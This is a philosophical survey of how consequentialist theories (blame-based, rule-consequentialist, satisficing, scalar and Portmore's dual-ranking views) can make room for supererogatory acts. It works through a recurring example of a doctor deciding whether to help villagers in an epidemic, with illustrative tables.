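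The account may also be circular in another way, though. If it is fitting to blame people only because they have done something wrong, we need to know which acts are wrong before we can say when blame is fitting. McElwee is neutral about whether wrongness simply consists in blame being fitting or the two are closely related in some other way. This neutrality matters more here than in a reply to Norcross. If wrongness explains why blame is fitting, then fitting blame is good evidence of where the line of duty falls, but the maximizer still has to explain why it falls there.

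Richard Chappell, another consequentialist, uses blame to draw the line in practice between permissible and impermissible giving. As McElwee reports, Chappell takes a typical person with a given income and asks whether they would warrant blame for giving away only a certain percentage of it. If they would, giving that little is impermissible. There may be no exact percentage at which blame stops being fitting. McElwee is confident that a moderately affluent person who gives half their income acts permissibly and that one who gives a pittance doesn't, but he thinks we could still be unsure about 8% or 10% after careful reflection. He would be more suspicious of a theory that produced a precise figure.

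In a 2020 chapter that McElwee quotes, Chappell recommends "deontic pluralism", which holds that we have most reason to do whatever is best, that we are obligated only to do enough good, and that reasons vary in weight by degrees. This is the clearest version of the compromise, since it keeps the maximizing "ought" and openly uses a different standard for obligation. McElwee's 2023 chapter proposes the "Critical Reaction Account" as the most promising account of what a requirement is.

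If blame fixes obligation, we need to know whose norms count, because people disagree about when blame is fitting. According to *Supererogation and Consequentialism*, McElwee accepted in 2010 that our moral requirements change as cultural expectations change. But expectations also differ between groups within a single culture. If a doctor's colleagues would blame the doctor for staying and the doctor's neighbours wouldn't, either one group's norms determine whether Stay is wrong, or Stay is wrong relative to the colleagues and permissible relative to the neighbours.

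McElwee's later paper suggests a way out by distinguishing the circumstances of the person who acts from those of the people who discuss the act. In a society with an established practice of giving 10%, it may be wrong to give only 7.5%. Where most people give much less, 7.5% may be enough. If a group of moral zealots discusses the same gift, their standards don't make it wrong, and a roomful of libertarians can't make it permissible to give nothing, because either group can be mistaken. So the colleagues' opinion matters only if an actual practice changes what it is reasonable to expect of the doctor. This seems right, but it requires facts about fitting blame that don't depend on what any group believes.

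Those facts are the proposal's main drawback for a consequentialist, because they don't depend on consequences either. McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, accepts this. He rejects *global* consequentialism, which evaluates rules, motives and everything else by their consequences, because many ethical concepts concern what there is reason to feel. In his 2022 paper he argues that global consequentialism even undermines the usual motivation for consequentialism, which is that we should care about how well the world goes. If caring about the world had bad consequences, a global consequentialist would have to say that we shouldn't care about it.

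Consequences can still affect obligations less directly. On McElwee's 2010 proposal, we can morally evaluate existing norms of blame and push for gradual reform. A successful campaign might make it normal for doctors to volunteer in epidemics, and those who stayed at home might then have reason to feel guilty. But he doubts that any *systematic* consequentialist theory of our obligations would be plausible. His conclusion is reasonable, but it won't satisfy a maximizer who hoped to derive the whole line between obligation and supererogation from consequences.

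### The best code of rules

Rule-consequentialism does this more systematically. In the version that *Supererogation and Consequentialism* takes from Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it, where value is measured in well-being, with some priority for the worst off. To internalize a code is roughly to make it part of one's conscience, so that one wants to follow its rules and feels guilty when one breaks them.

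The costs of getting people to internalize the code count too, and they explain how the best code could require less than the best act. Suppose that 100 doctors in each generation have to choose between Stay and Go, and another 100 people could help just as much by pressing a button at home. Each time someone helps, there is a net gain of 12. With some invented numbers for how people would respond, and for what each rule would cost to teach:

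| Rule | Number who help | Gain | Cost of teaching | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going is required | 90 | 1,080 | 900 | 180 |
| Going is only recommended | 40 | 480 | 100 | 380 |
| Pressing is required | 99 | 1,188 | 100 | 1,088 |
| Pressing is only recommended | 80 | 960 | 50 | 910 |

The best code requires pressing buttons because that is easy to teach, but it only recommends going because it is hard to make people feel that they must give up most of what they have. The maximizing rule can't distinguish the two cases, but rule-consequentialism can, using only consequences.

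This result depends, however, on how much value is lost in teaching a duty to go. If the loss were only 600, the duty would have a net value of 480, so it would belong in the best code and Stay would be wrong. A rule-consequentialist therefore can't be sure that staying is permissible without knowing quite a lot about human psychology. The common-sense judgment doesn't seem to depend on this information.

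Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, asks how anyone could do better than an ideal code requires, which he calls "the obvious problem" with rule-consequentialism. He answers that rules can set minimums. One code might require moderately well-off people to give *exactly* 10% of their income to charity, and another *at least* 10%. Giving 15% would be wrong under the first code but permissible and beyond duty under the second. The second code is almost certainly better, because it asks for the same minimum, so it shouldn't be harder to teach, and it doesn't stop anyone from giving more.

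The best-known objection to rule-consequentialism is a dilemma about cases where breaking a rule would do more good. If the theory requires breaking the rule, it seems to collapse into the maximizing rule. If it requires keeping the rule, it seems incoherent, because the point of having rules was to do as much good as possible. Jenkins thinks Hooker has answered this objection. Hooker defends rule-consequentialism because it fits our considered moral beliefs and unifies them under one principle, so the theory doesn't have to begin with a commitment to maximizing the good. But this answer is little help to someone who does begin with that commitment and only wants to know where duty ends. They still have to explain why a rule should matter when breaking it would be better.

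Suppose the demon now threatens to destroy a city unless each generation internalizes a rule requiring people to run into burning buildings. A code containing this rule now has much better expected consequences, so running in becomes a duty, even for someone whose own decision makes no difference to the city. Rule-consequentialists can reply that a threat directed at a whole moral code is less ordinary than a situation in which scapegoating someone is useful, and that such strange circumstances may justify a strange rule. But the passer-by's duty would still depend on a threat that has nothing to do with rescuing the person inside.

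### Reasons for asking less than the best

Besides being easier to teach, a less demanding code would, for several reasons, probably have better consequences. Urmson thought that asking too much would weaken the force of moral criticism. He compared it to Prohibition in the United States, when people got used to breaking one law and then lost respect for the law in general. If everyone who spends an evening watching television has acted wrongly, people may stop listening when someone tells them they have done wrong.

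Benn agrees that excessive demands are counter-productive, but thinks the damage comes from taking them too seriously. The psychological perfectionists in her comparison tend to avoid tasks, put them off, or abandon them halfway. People with scrupulosity, a religious form of the problem, can be so afraid of sinning that the fear interferes with their religious life. Benn suggests that people who feel morally required to do their best might avoid news about suffering, or spend so long looking for the best charity that they never donate to any.

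People can still aim high when morality requires less of them. Benn cites a review by Stoeber and Otto which found that striving for high standards without excessive concern over mistakes is associated with higher achievement and less procrastination. A morality with supererogatory acts would encourage the same combination, because people could aim to do more than they have to without fearing blame if they fell short.

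These are mostly correlations, and they come from studies of essays, careers and religious observance, not of people who believe in maximizing morality. It isn't clear how many people would react to a demanding morality with anxiety and how many would just try harder. Benn allows that a sense of obligation may sometimes motivate heroic acts, and she doesn't try to say where the line of duty should fall. Her argument makes it plausible that the best code requires less than perfection, but that code might still require much more than most people do now.

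As *Supererogation and Consequentialism* summarizes, Jussi Suikkanen gives a different kind of reason. He argues that having several permissible options can itself be valuable. Many people enjoy being free to choose, and their choices can teach them about themselves and express what they are like. Having the choice can also symbolize recognition of their capacity to reason. If the doctor is free to stay, for example, going may reveal more about the doctor's character than if going were compulsory.

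This argument may overestimate how much freedom a duty takes away. Benn criticizes a related argument that supererogatory acts are valuable because people perform them more autonomously than duties. Suppose you promised a friend a lift home from a party. You might drive them only to avoid their anger. But if you do it because you promised and they have no other way home, you act autonomously even though you have a duty. Similarly, a doctor who had a duty to go could go for the villagers' sake, and this would reveal a lot about the doctor. Suikkanen's other points are less vulnerable to this reply, since people may simply like having a choice that nobody could blame them for. It is still unclear how much that is worth compared with the villagers' lives.

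Under the maximizing rule, these would only be reasons to encourage a useful false belief. But Benn points out that on theories like rule-utilitarianism, what it is best to believe about our obligations can help determine what they are. If the best code permits staying, the doctor really is permitted to stay, and there are supererogatory acts.

### Keeping the maximizing "ought"

These theories are harder to combine with the maximizing "ought" when people would blame someone for doing the best act or the code would forbid it. Suppose the doctor has promised to see a patient, and breaking the promise would raise the total from 10 to 11. The best code presumably forbids breaking promises for such small gains. If "ought" still applies to the act with the highest total, the doctor *ought* to break the promise and *must not* break it.

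McNamara's logic rules this out, since "must" implies "ought". A rule-consequentialist could follow McNamara and say that we ought to do the best of the *permissible* acts, but then we sometimes ought to do less than the best we can. As McElwee notes, standard forms of rule-consequentialism don't rank acts by their consequences, so they have no maximizing "ought" unless someone adds one.

Ferry, McElwee and Chappell keep it, but they face a similar conflict. A surgeon who killed one patient to save five others with the organs might bring about the best consequences, yet most people would think it fitting to blame the surgeon. If they are right, the surgeon had most reason to do something wrong. The alternative is to say that it is never fitting to blame people for doing what is best, which avoids the conflict but permits the killing.

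Inefficient self-sacrifice causes the same problem here as it did for McNamara's model. If the villagers would gain only 5, it would hardly be fitting to blame the doctor for going, and the best code probably wouldn't forbid it, so both proposals can permit the sacrifice. This improves on the maximizing rule, but staying at home is then the better of two permissible acts, and therefore the supererogatory one.

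Jenkins can avoid this because he defines supererogatory acts as those that admirably involve more personal sacrifice or risk than the code demands, without breaking any of its rules. They needn't have better consequences than duty requires. Staying at home involves no sacrifice, so it doesn't qualify. Pointless sacrifices don't qualify either, such as cycling to a distant hospital to visit your aunt when you could have driven. But if the doctor's inefficient sacrifice is admirable enough to count, it goes beyond duty while doing less good than staying at home. Maximizers who accept this need a second measure of what makes an act morally better, one that doesn't determine what they think the doctor ought to do.

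## Requiring only enough good, or requiring nothing

A consequentialist can permit less than the best without a theory of blame or a code of rules. *Satisficing* consequentialists keep a single ranking of acts by their consequences but permit any act that does enough good, even if another act would do more. *Scalar* consequentialists set no threshold for permissibility and say only which acts are better than others, and by how much.

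### Good enough

In economics, "satisficing" means settling for an acceptable option to save the trouble of finding the best one. This is really a way of maximizing, because it takes the effort of searching into account. Michael Slote's 1984 proposal is more radical. As *Supererogation and Consequentialism* states it, an act is permissible if and only if its consequences are good enough compared with those of the agent's other options. Agents may choose such an act even when they know a better one is available.

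Grigore explains that Slote divides the traditional rule into two claims. The first is that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are, and the second is that those consequences have to be the best available. Slote keeps the first and drops the second.

Slote imagines a warrior who has died in a good cause. Before he enters Paradise, the gods grant him one wish for the family he leaves behind, and he wishes for them to be comfortably well off. He could have wished for something even better, but it seems harsh to say that he acted wrongly. Slote thinks self-interested choices can work the same way. Suppose a woman selling her house decides on an acceptable price based on what she paid for it, what her next house will cost and what similar houses sell for. Slote thinks it is rational for her to take the first offer at that price, even if she knows she could get more.

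If a total of 10 is good enough in the doctor example, Stay (10) and Go (22) are both permissible. Go is better, so it is supererogatory. This doesn't depend on an exact tie, so Go would still be supererogatory if the villagers gained 19 or 21 instead of 20.

Inefficient self-sacrifice is still a problem. If the villagers would gain only 5, Go totals 7, which is below the threshold, so the doctor's sacrifice is wrong. Lowering the threshold to 7 would permit the sacrifice, but it would also make staying at home supererogatory.

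It also isn't clear how to set the threshold. Slote suggests some percentage of the best available total. Thomas Hurka calls this *comparative* satisficing and contrasts it with *absolute* satisficing, which sets a fixed standard. If the villagers stood to gain 40, Go would total 42. Stay would still meet a fixed standard of 10 but fall well short of half the best total. Hurka thinks Slote needs the absolute version, because in a very bad situation the comparative one might require only a slight improvement.

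A high threshold leaves less room for supererogation than common sense does. Grigore discusses Slote's example of a doctor who volunteers in India because the country interests him, although he could do more good elsewhere. On Slote's view, going where he would do the most good is supererogatory. But if the threshold is so high that he must volunteer somewhere to meet it, then volunteering is a duty, and most people think it is optional.

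### When the better option costs nothing

Lowering the threshold creates a worse problem, which Tim Mulgan illustrates with the Magic Game. Achilles is locked in a room with a computer that shows how many people live below the poverty line. If he types a number, that many people will escape poverty and the door will open. Every number takes the same negligible effort to type, and none requires any sacrifice. Suppose the screen shows a million and Achilles types 900,000. When someone asks why he left 100,000 people in poverty, he says that he is a satisficing consequentialist and that 900,000 is good enough.

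If Achilles is right about the threshold, he has done nothing wrong, and typing a million would have been supererogatory. But people think the best act is a duty in just this sort of case. Similarly, if a total of 10 is good enough to permit the doctor to stay at home, it also permits the doctor not to press a button that would cure the villagers.

Philip Pettit objects that calling an option "good enough" does not justify choosing it over a better available one. This seems right when nothing else counts in favour of the worse option. A doctor who stays at home can at least cite the 8 units of welfare that would be lost by going, whereas Achilles can cite nothing in favour of his choice.

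Slote could reply that the warrior can't justify doing less by citing a sacrifice either, since a bigger wish would have required none. But the warrior's family will be comfortable whichever wish he makes, while the people Achilles leaves out will still be poor. This suggests that the warrior is excused because nobody is left in need. A satisficer could adopt that as the standard for what is good enough. Achilles would then be acting wrongly, but so would the doctor who stays at home, because the villagers are in need.

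The house sale example gives satisficing little support. James Dreier, whose argument Grigore reports, thinks accepting the lower price seems rational only because we imagine that the seller values a quick sale more than the extra money. If so, she is maximizing. To satisfice, she would have to prefer having more money, all things considered, and still accept less, which looks irrational. A satisficer could reply that people should maximize in their own affairs but may satisfice in morality. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* points out that this is coherent but leaves the theory with little to recommend it beyond its room for supererogation.

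In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of the theory he formulates lets agents act to prevent a better outcome. Suppose a relief team is about to cure the villagers while the doctor stays at home, for a total of 30. The doctor could phone and send the team away, leaving a total of 10. If 10 is good enough, the doctor may make the call, and not making it is supererogatory.

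### Enough effort

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to avoid these results by changing what has to be "enough". On his view, people must do as much good as they can within a limit on the effort required of them. More exactly, let X be the most willpower an agent can be required to use in the circumstances. An act is permissible if and only if no alternative would do more good without taking more willpower than the greater of X and what the act itself takes.

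Suppose that X is 20 for our doctor, and that the two cases look like this:

| Case | Act | Total welfare | Willpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Stay | 10 | 0 |
| Epidemic | Go | 22 | 50 |
| Button | Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Button | Press | 22 | 1 |

Unlike a simple threshold, a limit on effort treats the epidemic and the button differently. The doctor has to press the button, because pressing does more good and takes only 1 unit of willpower. In the epidemic, Stay is permissible because the only better act, Go, takes 50 units. Go is also permissible because nothing does more good, so it is supererogatory. Under this limit, Achilles must type the highest number, and the doctor mustn't send the relief team away.

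Chappell measures burdens by willpower instead of welfare partly because of two cases. In one, you could save many lives by donating a large part of your savings, which you have never considered doing. In the other, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, and it will go through unless you cancel it. You have dreamed about it and are getting used to the idea. The financial cost is the same, but Chappell thinks asking you not to cancel is much less demanding than asking you to donate in the first case. He also points out that regular exercise can feel like a burden even when it is good for you.

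Chappell sets X separately for each person, at the amount of willpower they must be willing to use to show adequate concern for others and so avoid deserving blame. A selfish person has to make up for a lack of natural concern, so their limit is higher, which prevents people from escaping their duties by being callous. This also helps with Kagan's objection that a permission to favour oneself would permit harming others. Most doctors can easily refrain from stealing the villagers' medicine, and a greedy doctor who finds it difficult has a higher limit. But as with the other proposals based on blame, consequences alone no longer determine where duty ends.

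The focus on willpower has some odd results. Suppose two soldiers could each save their comrades by jumping on a grenade. One would have to overcome terror, while the other is so selfless that jumping would take no effort. On Chappell's view, the terrified soldier may stand still, but the selfless one is required to jump. This would vindicate some heroes who say they only did what they had to. But both soldiers would lose their lives, and that seems enough to make the sacrifice optional for either.

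Chappell accepts a similar verdict about Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions. Adam can save either five strangers or his best friend. He knows he will be devastated for the rest of his life if his friend dies, but at the moment he would find it easy to choose the strangers. Assuming that saving the five is morally best, Chappell thinks Adam has to save them. Chappell suggests that readers who disagree could count both willpower and welfare as burdens, but he doesn't favour this because it is unclear how to balance the two.

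Chappell considers a different objection the most serious. The view seems to forbid training for a marathon whenever the same willpower would do more good if you used it to help people. He replies that it might be very difficult to *never* put effort into anything but morality, and that giving up one hobby may feel like the first step towards that. If someone really could give up their hobbies easily, he thinks they should. His reply makes allowances for human weakness, but few for a strong-willed person who simply wants to run a marathon.

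The view also forbids inefficient sacrifices. If going would produce a total of only 7, the doctor could do more good with less effort by staying home, so the view counts going as wrong. Slater argues in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that the view still permits murder in some choices among three options.

Even so, Chappell's version fits a maximizer best, because it keeps the maximizing "ought" and uses the effort limit only for permissibility. Chappell allows that going may count only as "weak" supererogation, because its difficulty defeats a presumption that it is required. He doesn't think consequentialists should want anything stronger.

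### No threshold at all

Norcross objects to both maximizing and satisficing because they treat rightness as all or nothing, so that, as he puts it, "a moral miss is as good as a mile". Utilitarians care about consequences that come in degrees, and he sees no reason why they should attach special importance to any point on the scale.

Suppose rich people have a duty to give 10% of their income to charity. Giving 9% is wrong, giving 10% is right, and giving 11% or 12% is supererogatory. Smith is wavering between 9% and 10%, while Jones is wavering between 11% and 12%. In each case the difference is $5,000. Norcross thinks a utilitarian should put the same effort into persuading each of them to give more, because the money will do the same amount of good whoever gives it. But if the line between right and wrong were important, it would matter more to persuade Smith.

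He strengthens the argument by making the second donor's decision slightly more important. Suppose each donor has a duty to give $10,000:

| Donor | Larger gift | Smaller gift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | $10,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Jones | $9,000 | $7,999 | $1,001 |

Only Smith might do his duty, since Jones will fall short whichever amount he gives. If doing one's duty had any significant value of its own, that value would outweigh a dollar, and we should persuade Smith. But no utilitarian would think that persuading Smith is more important than persuading Jones.

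This is a good argument against treating wrongdoing as an additional bad consequence, but it doesn't show that there is no such thing as wrongdoing. A satisficer can say that the threshold determines whether Smith deserves blame, not how urgently the poor need his money. Chappell, for example, thinks there is a sharp difference between deserving some blame, however slight, and deserving none. If Smith gave another $1,000, he might no longer deserve blame, even though persuading Jones would do more good.

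Norcross also argues that any threshold is arbitrary, including the maximizer's. We make a fuss about the difference between first and second place in a race, even when it is a fraction of a second, but we also give medals to the top three and could have honoured them all equally. He thinks calling 10% right and 9% wrong is a similar convention.

Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that Norcross can't justify the claim that a threshold will *always* be arbitrary, and that there is no general problem with deriving an absolute property like wrongness from one that comes in degrees. The maximizer's threshold does seem less arbitrary than 10%, since the best option, where there is one, is the top of the ranking. But Norcross could answer that a line can be natural without being important. In his example, two gods are each about to toss a coin. Bart will create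 a world that is either barely good (+1) or barely bad (−1), while Lisa will create one that is either good (+1) or spectacularly good (+1 billion). If you can advise only one of them, you should obviously advise Lisa, even though only Bart's two possible worlds fall on different sides of the line between good and bad.

### Supererogation without duty

On the scalar view, going to the village is 12 units better than staying at home, and the doctor has correspondingly more moral reason to go. There is no further fact about whether the doctor is required to go. Norcross accepts that, strictly speaking, the view eliminates supererogation as well as duty, because an act can't go beyond a duty that doesn't exist.

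Instead, he explains the belief in supererogation by saying that some acts are much better than we would expect from "a reasonably decent person in the circumstances". This explanation fits the familiar cases quite well. A reasonably decent doctor would press the button but might not go to the village, so only going exceeds what we would expect.

The explanation depends on what "expect" means, though. If it means "predict", what counts as heroic depends on how people usually behave. In a society where most doctors sold fake medicine, a doctor's honesty could count as heroic. If it means "be *entitled* to expect", it sounds like a demand, and Norcross wants to do without demands. Tying the standard to decency avoids the first problem only if we can say what makes someone decent enough without mentioning what they have to do.

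Gerald Lang objects that, if consequences give us reasons to act, those reasons plausibly generate obligations. Believers in supererogation dispute this step in the doctor's case, where they think there is more reason to go but no obligation. Norcross similarly argues that if "right" simply meant "supported by the strongest reasons", people who believe in supererogation would be confused about the meaning of a word, which he finds highly implausible. But his argument shows only that the strongest reason isn't an obligation by definition, not that reasons never produce obligations. Lang can still ask why a very strong reason to press the button, and no reason not to, doesn't produce one.

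*Supererogation and Consequentialism* also reports McElwee's worry that our moral practices would be poorer without concepts like obligation and permission, and that it would be strange for moral philosophers to end up with a more limited vocabulary than everyone else. Norcross agrees that it might be useful for people to keep talking about right and wrong, but he denies that these words describe anything fundamental and argues that morality can guide us without them. For example, the fact that cauliflower is better for you than pizza can influence what you eat without requiring you to eat cauliflower.

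This reply works for the lunch case, but it misses something important about the doctor. According to common sense, going is better and staying is also permissible. The scalar view keeps the first judgment but can't make the second true in the intended sense, because it doesn't count staying home as wrong only in the way that it doesn't count selling fake medicine as wrong.

### Right and wrong in context

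In *Morality by degrees*, his book-length defence of the scalar view, Norcross (2020) still denies that consequentialism has room for a theory of right action at its fundamental level. But he also offers a contextualist account of words like "right" and "permissible", on which the standard an act has to meet depends on the context in which people discuss it.

Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, finds it baffling to combine scalar consequentialism with a contextualist account of rightness. If scalar consequentialism rules out every positive account of rightness, Norcross can't add one. If it is only the view that rightness isn't *fundamental* to consequentialism, he can add the contextualist account, but other consequentialists can add a maximizing or satisficing one just as consistently. Kagan is also unpersuaded that the demands of maximizing give us a reason to abandon rightness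 altogether, since a satisficing theory with a low enough threshold would avoid them too.

On Kagan's more modest reading, the scalar view doesn't settle whether any act is supererogatory. Adding the maximizing rule would exclude such acts, and adding a satisficing rule would allow them.

Contextualism allows supererogatory acts, but only relative to the standard used in a particular conversation. Suppose the doctor's colleagues are discussing the epidemic and take it for granted that doctors volunteer. They could truly say that it would be wrong to stay. The neighbours, who have lower standards, could truly say that staying would be permissible and that going would be more than the doctor had to do. Both groups would be talking about the same act with the same consequences, but going would be supererogatory only by the neighbours' standard, and there would be no further fact about which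 standard was correct. This might be a good theory of how we use the word "duty", but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the doctor really is free to stay, whatever the colleagues say.

In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, a response to several critics, Norcross (2025) describes Mason's worry that the scalar approach doesn't properly accommodate blame and moral responsibility. The same worry applies to supererogation, since whether Urmson's stay-at-home doctors deserve reproach doesn't seem to depend on who is discussing them.

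### Are these theories less demanding?

Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that neither theory is inherently less demanding than maximizing, though both seem to be. He says the complaint that a theory is too demanding could mean either that its *requirements* are too burdensome or that it implies people have *most reason*, all things considered, to do burdensome things. Case prefers the second interpretation. A burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone considers useless still imposes requirements, but it would be strange to worry about them if they gave us no reason to do anything.

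If he is right, removing requirements doesn't help unless it also weakens our reasons. Norcross says that the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid it as the wrongness of producing it would. He needs to say something like this, or the theory would seem to ask too little of a potential murderer. Case uses it to argue as follows:

1. Scalar consequentialism gives us as much reason not to murder for profit as maximizing consequentialism does.
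2. Maximizing consequentialism gives us decisive reason not to murder for profit.
3. So the same is true of scalar consequentialism.
4. On the scalar view, we have just as much reason to give everything we can spare to famine relief.
5. So, on the scalar view, we have decisive reason to give it all away.

The same goes for satisficing consequentialists if they agree with maximizers about the strength of our reasons and differ only in calling fewer acts wrong. Someone could avoid the conclusion by saying that moral reasons don't always outweigh personal ones. But, as Case points out, a maximizer could say that too.

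One might reply that a theory with requirements is more demanding because it exposes people to blame. Case answers that maximizing consequentialism doesn't by itself imply that anyone *deserves* blame. J. J. C. Smart, who defended maximizing utilitarianism, thought we should ask whom it would be useful to blame instead of who is responsible.

Case's argument doesn't show that satisficing fails to make room for supererogation. A theory can permit the doctor to stay even if there is decisive reason to go, and going would still be optional and better. But this permission would disappoint anyone who thought that losing 8 units out of 10 was a *good reason* to stay, because the doctor who stayed would do nothing wrong but would still be acting against the balance of reasons.

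## Ranking acts by two standards

A doctor who stays at home to avoid losing 8 units of welfare seems to have a good reason for staying, not just permission to ignore the reasons for going. A theory could let that reason limit the doctor's duty without making Stay as morally good as Go. Such a theory would need one standard for which acts are morally better and another for which are permissible.

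### Dividing moral values

Zimmerman thinks a maximizing theory can make room for supererogation only if it ranks acts by two separate kinds of value. He calls the values that determine duty *deontic* and the others *non-deontic*. A supererogatory act can then have the same deontic value as an alternative but more non-deontic value. People still have to maximize, but only deontic value.

Suppose keeping promises is a deontic value and helping people is a non-deontic one. If you have promised a friend a lot of help, you have to give it. If you have promised nothing, giving a little help is supererogatory, even though it does your friend less good than the promised help would. These judgments are consistent because each act is compared only with the alternatives available in its own situation. People seem to divide values in a similar way whenever they tell someone that they should do something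 but don't have to.

Giving the agent's interests extra weight within a single ranking can't replace a second standard, because self-sacrifice is then optional only when the weighted totals tie. For example, if the doctor's welfare counts three times as much as anyone else's, Stay scores 30 (10 × 3) and Go scores 26 (2 × 3, plus 20 for the villagers), so the maximizing rule forbids the doctor to go. Zimmerman adds that supererogation needn't involve the agent's interests. A theory on which helping people is obligatory and helping animals is supererogatory is coherent, though it might be wrong.

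Zimmerman also argues that non-maximizing theories need the division just as much. There may be no such theories, since Ross's can be read as requiring us to maximize compliance with the most stringent duties, and Kant's as requiring us to maximize compliance with the Categorical Imperative. Zimmerman thinks such readings can be accurate even if they look gimmicky. Any theory that can't be read this way must still explain how an act can be good without being obligatory, which seems to require a value that the act's deontic status doesn't reflect.

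Zimmerman argues that no value can directly determine both which acts are obligatory and which optional acts are better than others. An apparent counterexample is a version of rule-utilitarianism on which the rules that best promote welfare determine what is obligatory, and some optional acts are better than others because they promote more welfare. Zimmerman replies that welfare determines what is obligatory only indirectly in this theory, through the rules.

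This shows what a solution would have to look like, but not that one exists. Zimmerman leaves open whether anyone can justify dividing values in this way, and thinks there is "very good reason" to doubt our common opinions about which acts are supererogatory.

### Value from the agent's position

Consequentialists usually assume that if one outcome is better than another, it is better from everyone's point of view. Portmore doubts that this captures everything agents have reason to care about. Suppose you can either save your own daughter or ensure that a stranger saves his. His daughter is slightly more gifted and would contribute slightly more to the world, so the outcome in which she lives is impersonally a little better. But you have more reason to want your own daughter to live, and a parent who cared no more about this than about a small gain in impersonal good would be open to moral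 criticism.

In *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation*, Portmore (2003) argues that maximizing act-consequentialism can allow supererogatory acts if it ranks outcomes from the agent's own position. On this view, agents ought always to bring about the outcome that ranks best from that position. According to the abstract, they have a moral option whenever looking after their own interests would be morally worse but better from their position, all things considered. The doctor has such an option if avoiding the loss of 8 units matters enough.

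This avoids the problem with the single weighted ranking only because it compares the outcomes twice. If the doctor were morally required to bring about whichever outcome is better all things considered, going would be wrong. Portmore's later theory includes both comparisons in its rule for permissibility.

### The dual-ranking rule

*Supererogation and Consequentialism* reports Portmore's 2011 rule that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has an outcome that the agent has *both* more moral reason to want and more reason to want, all things considered. An alternative that ranks higher by only one of these standards doesn't make the act wrong.

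To apply the rule to the doctor, let the moral score be the villagers' welfare, and let the overall score be the villagers' welfare plus three times the doctor's:

| Case | Act | Doctor | Villagers | Moral score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Original | Go | 2 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Safer journey | Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Safer journey | Go | 8 | 20 | 20 | 44 |

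In the original case, Go ranks higher morally and Stay ranks higher overall. Neither ranks higher on both standards, so both are permissible, and Go is morally better. If the journey would leave the doctor with 8 units instead of 2, Go would rank higher on both, so Go would be required and Stay would be wrong. The rule also requires the doctor to press the button that cures the villagers from home, because pressing it scores 12 morally and 42 overall, while doing nothing scores 0 and 30.

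Go is supererogatory for any gain to the villagers up to 24, where the overall scores are equal, so the result does not depend on an exact tie. Go is supererogatory even if the villagers gain only 5, because it then scores 5 on the moral ranking and Stay scores 0. Most of the other proposals either forbid this inefficient sacrifice or make staying at home the supererogatory act.

Portmore describes one of several similar but simpler rules, Ted Sider's 1993 *self-other utilitarianism*. Under this view, an act is wrong only if some alternative produces both more welfare for other people and more welfare in total. It permits you to give away your last two aspirins to relieve someone else's headache, even if it is slightly milder than yours. It also permits Abe, alone on a desert island, to sit still while ants bite him. That is stupid of him, but it doesn't seem immoral, since it affects nobody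 else.

Sider's rule doesn't let people *favour* themselves, though. Portmore imagines a utopia in which your blood could make a drug that would give each of eight billion and one people one extra unit of the mildest pleasure. Extracting the blood would kill you, at a loss of eight billion units. Sider's rule requires you to sacrifice your life because the net gain is one unit.

A version that Portmore names after Scheffler replaces total welfare with *egoistically adjusted* welfare, which counts the agent's own welfare, say, ten times. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* lists Vessel's egoistically adjusted utilitarianism alongside Sider's theory as a relative of the dual-ranking view. With a multiplier of 3 for the dual-ranking rule, the doctor's options compare as follows:

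| Villagers' gain | Maximizing rule | Sider's rule | Dual-ranking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Go is wrong | Both permissible | Both permissible |
| 20 | Stay is wrong | Stay is wrong | Both permissible |
| 30 | Stay is wrong | Stay is wrong | Stay is wrong |

Kagan's objection about harming people still applies to the simple version, which permits the doctor to steal the villagers' medicine if the gains and losses are the same as for staying at home. Portmore suggests multiplying a loss, for instance by 500, in both scores if the agent causes it by violating a moral constraint. The theft then ranks far lower on both. This works only because it gives the doctor more reason to avoid causing a loss than to prevent an equal one. Someone drawn to consequentialism because they think equal harms matter equally may not want this repair.

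### Why the doctor's own good should affect duty

Portmore distinguishes *moral reasons*, which count morally for or against an act, from *morally relevant reasons*, which help determine its moral status. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that only moral reasons can determine what is morally required. The doctor's loss may be morally relevant without being a moral reason, so that it can make staying permissible without making it morally better.

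Portmore supports this with two versions of a case. Fiona is about to move her savings into her current account so that she can buy a home. She can click TRANSFER to do this, or click DONATE to send the money to Oxfam instead. Donating would greatly benefit some strangers, but she wouldn't be able to buy the home. Most people think it is permissible for her to click TRANSFER.

In the other version, a philanthropist has promised to give Oxfam the same amount if Fiona clicks DONATE, and she will get her home whichever button she clicks. Now it seems she has to click DONATE. The strangers gain just as much as before, so the moral reason to help them should be just as strong. But Fiona no longer stands to lose anything, so her interest in the home must have prevented the moral reason from producing a duty in the original case.

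This argument won't persuade Kagan, who can say that Fiona has to donate in both versions. A utilitarian could also accept that her loss makes the difference but insist that it is a *moral* reason, since her welfare counts as much as anyone's. But if moral reasons alone justified keeping the money, it would be hard to explain why giving it away is morally better.

Portmore has a more general argument for giving the overall ranking a say in what is wrong. The conclusion is moral rationalism, here the claim that nobody ever has sufficient reason to act wrongly:

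1. An act is wrong only if someone who did it freely and knowingly would be blameworthy.
2. Someone who does an act freely and knowingly is blameworthy only if they lack sufficient reason to do it.
3. So an act is wrong only if the agent lacks sufficient reason to do it.

Portmore finds the first premise intuitive and defends the second. People are open to blame only if they are able to respond to reasons. If someone could be blameworthy for an act they had sufficient reason to do, then using this ability flawlessly could lead them to act in a blameworthy way. Portmore finds this implication strange, because the same ability makes people open to blame.

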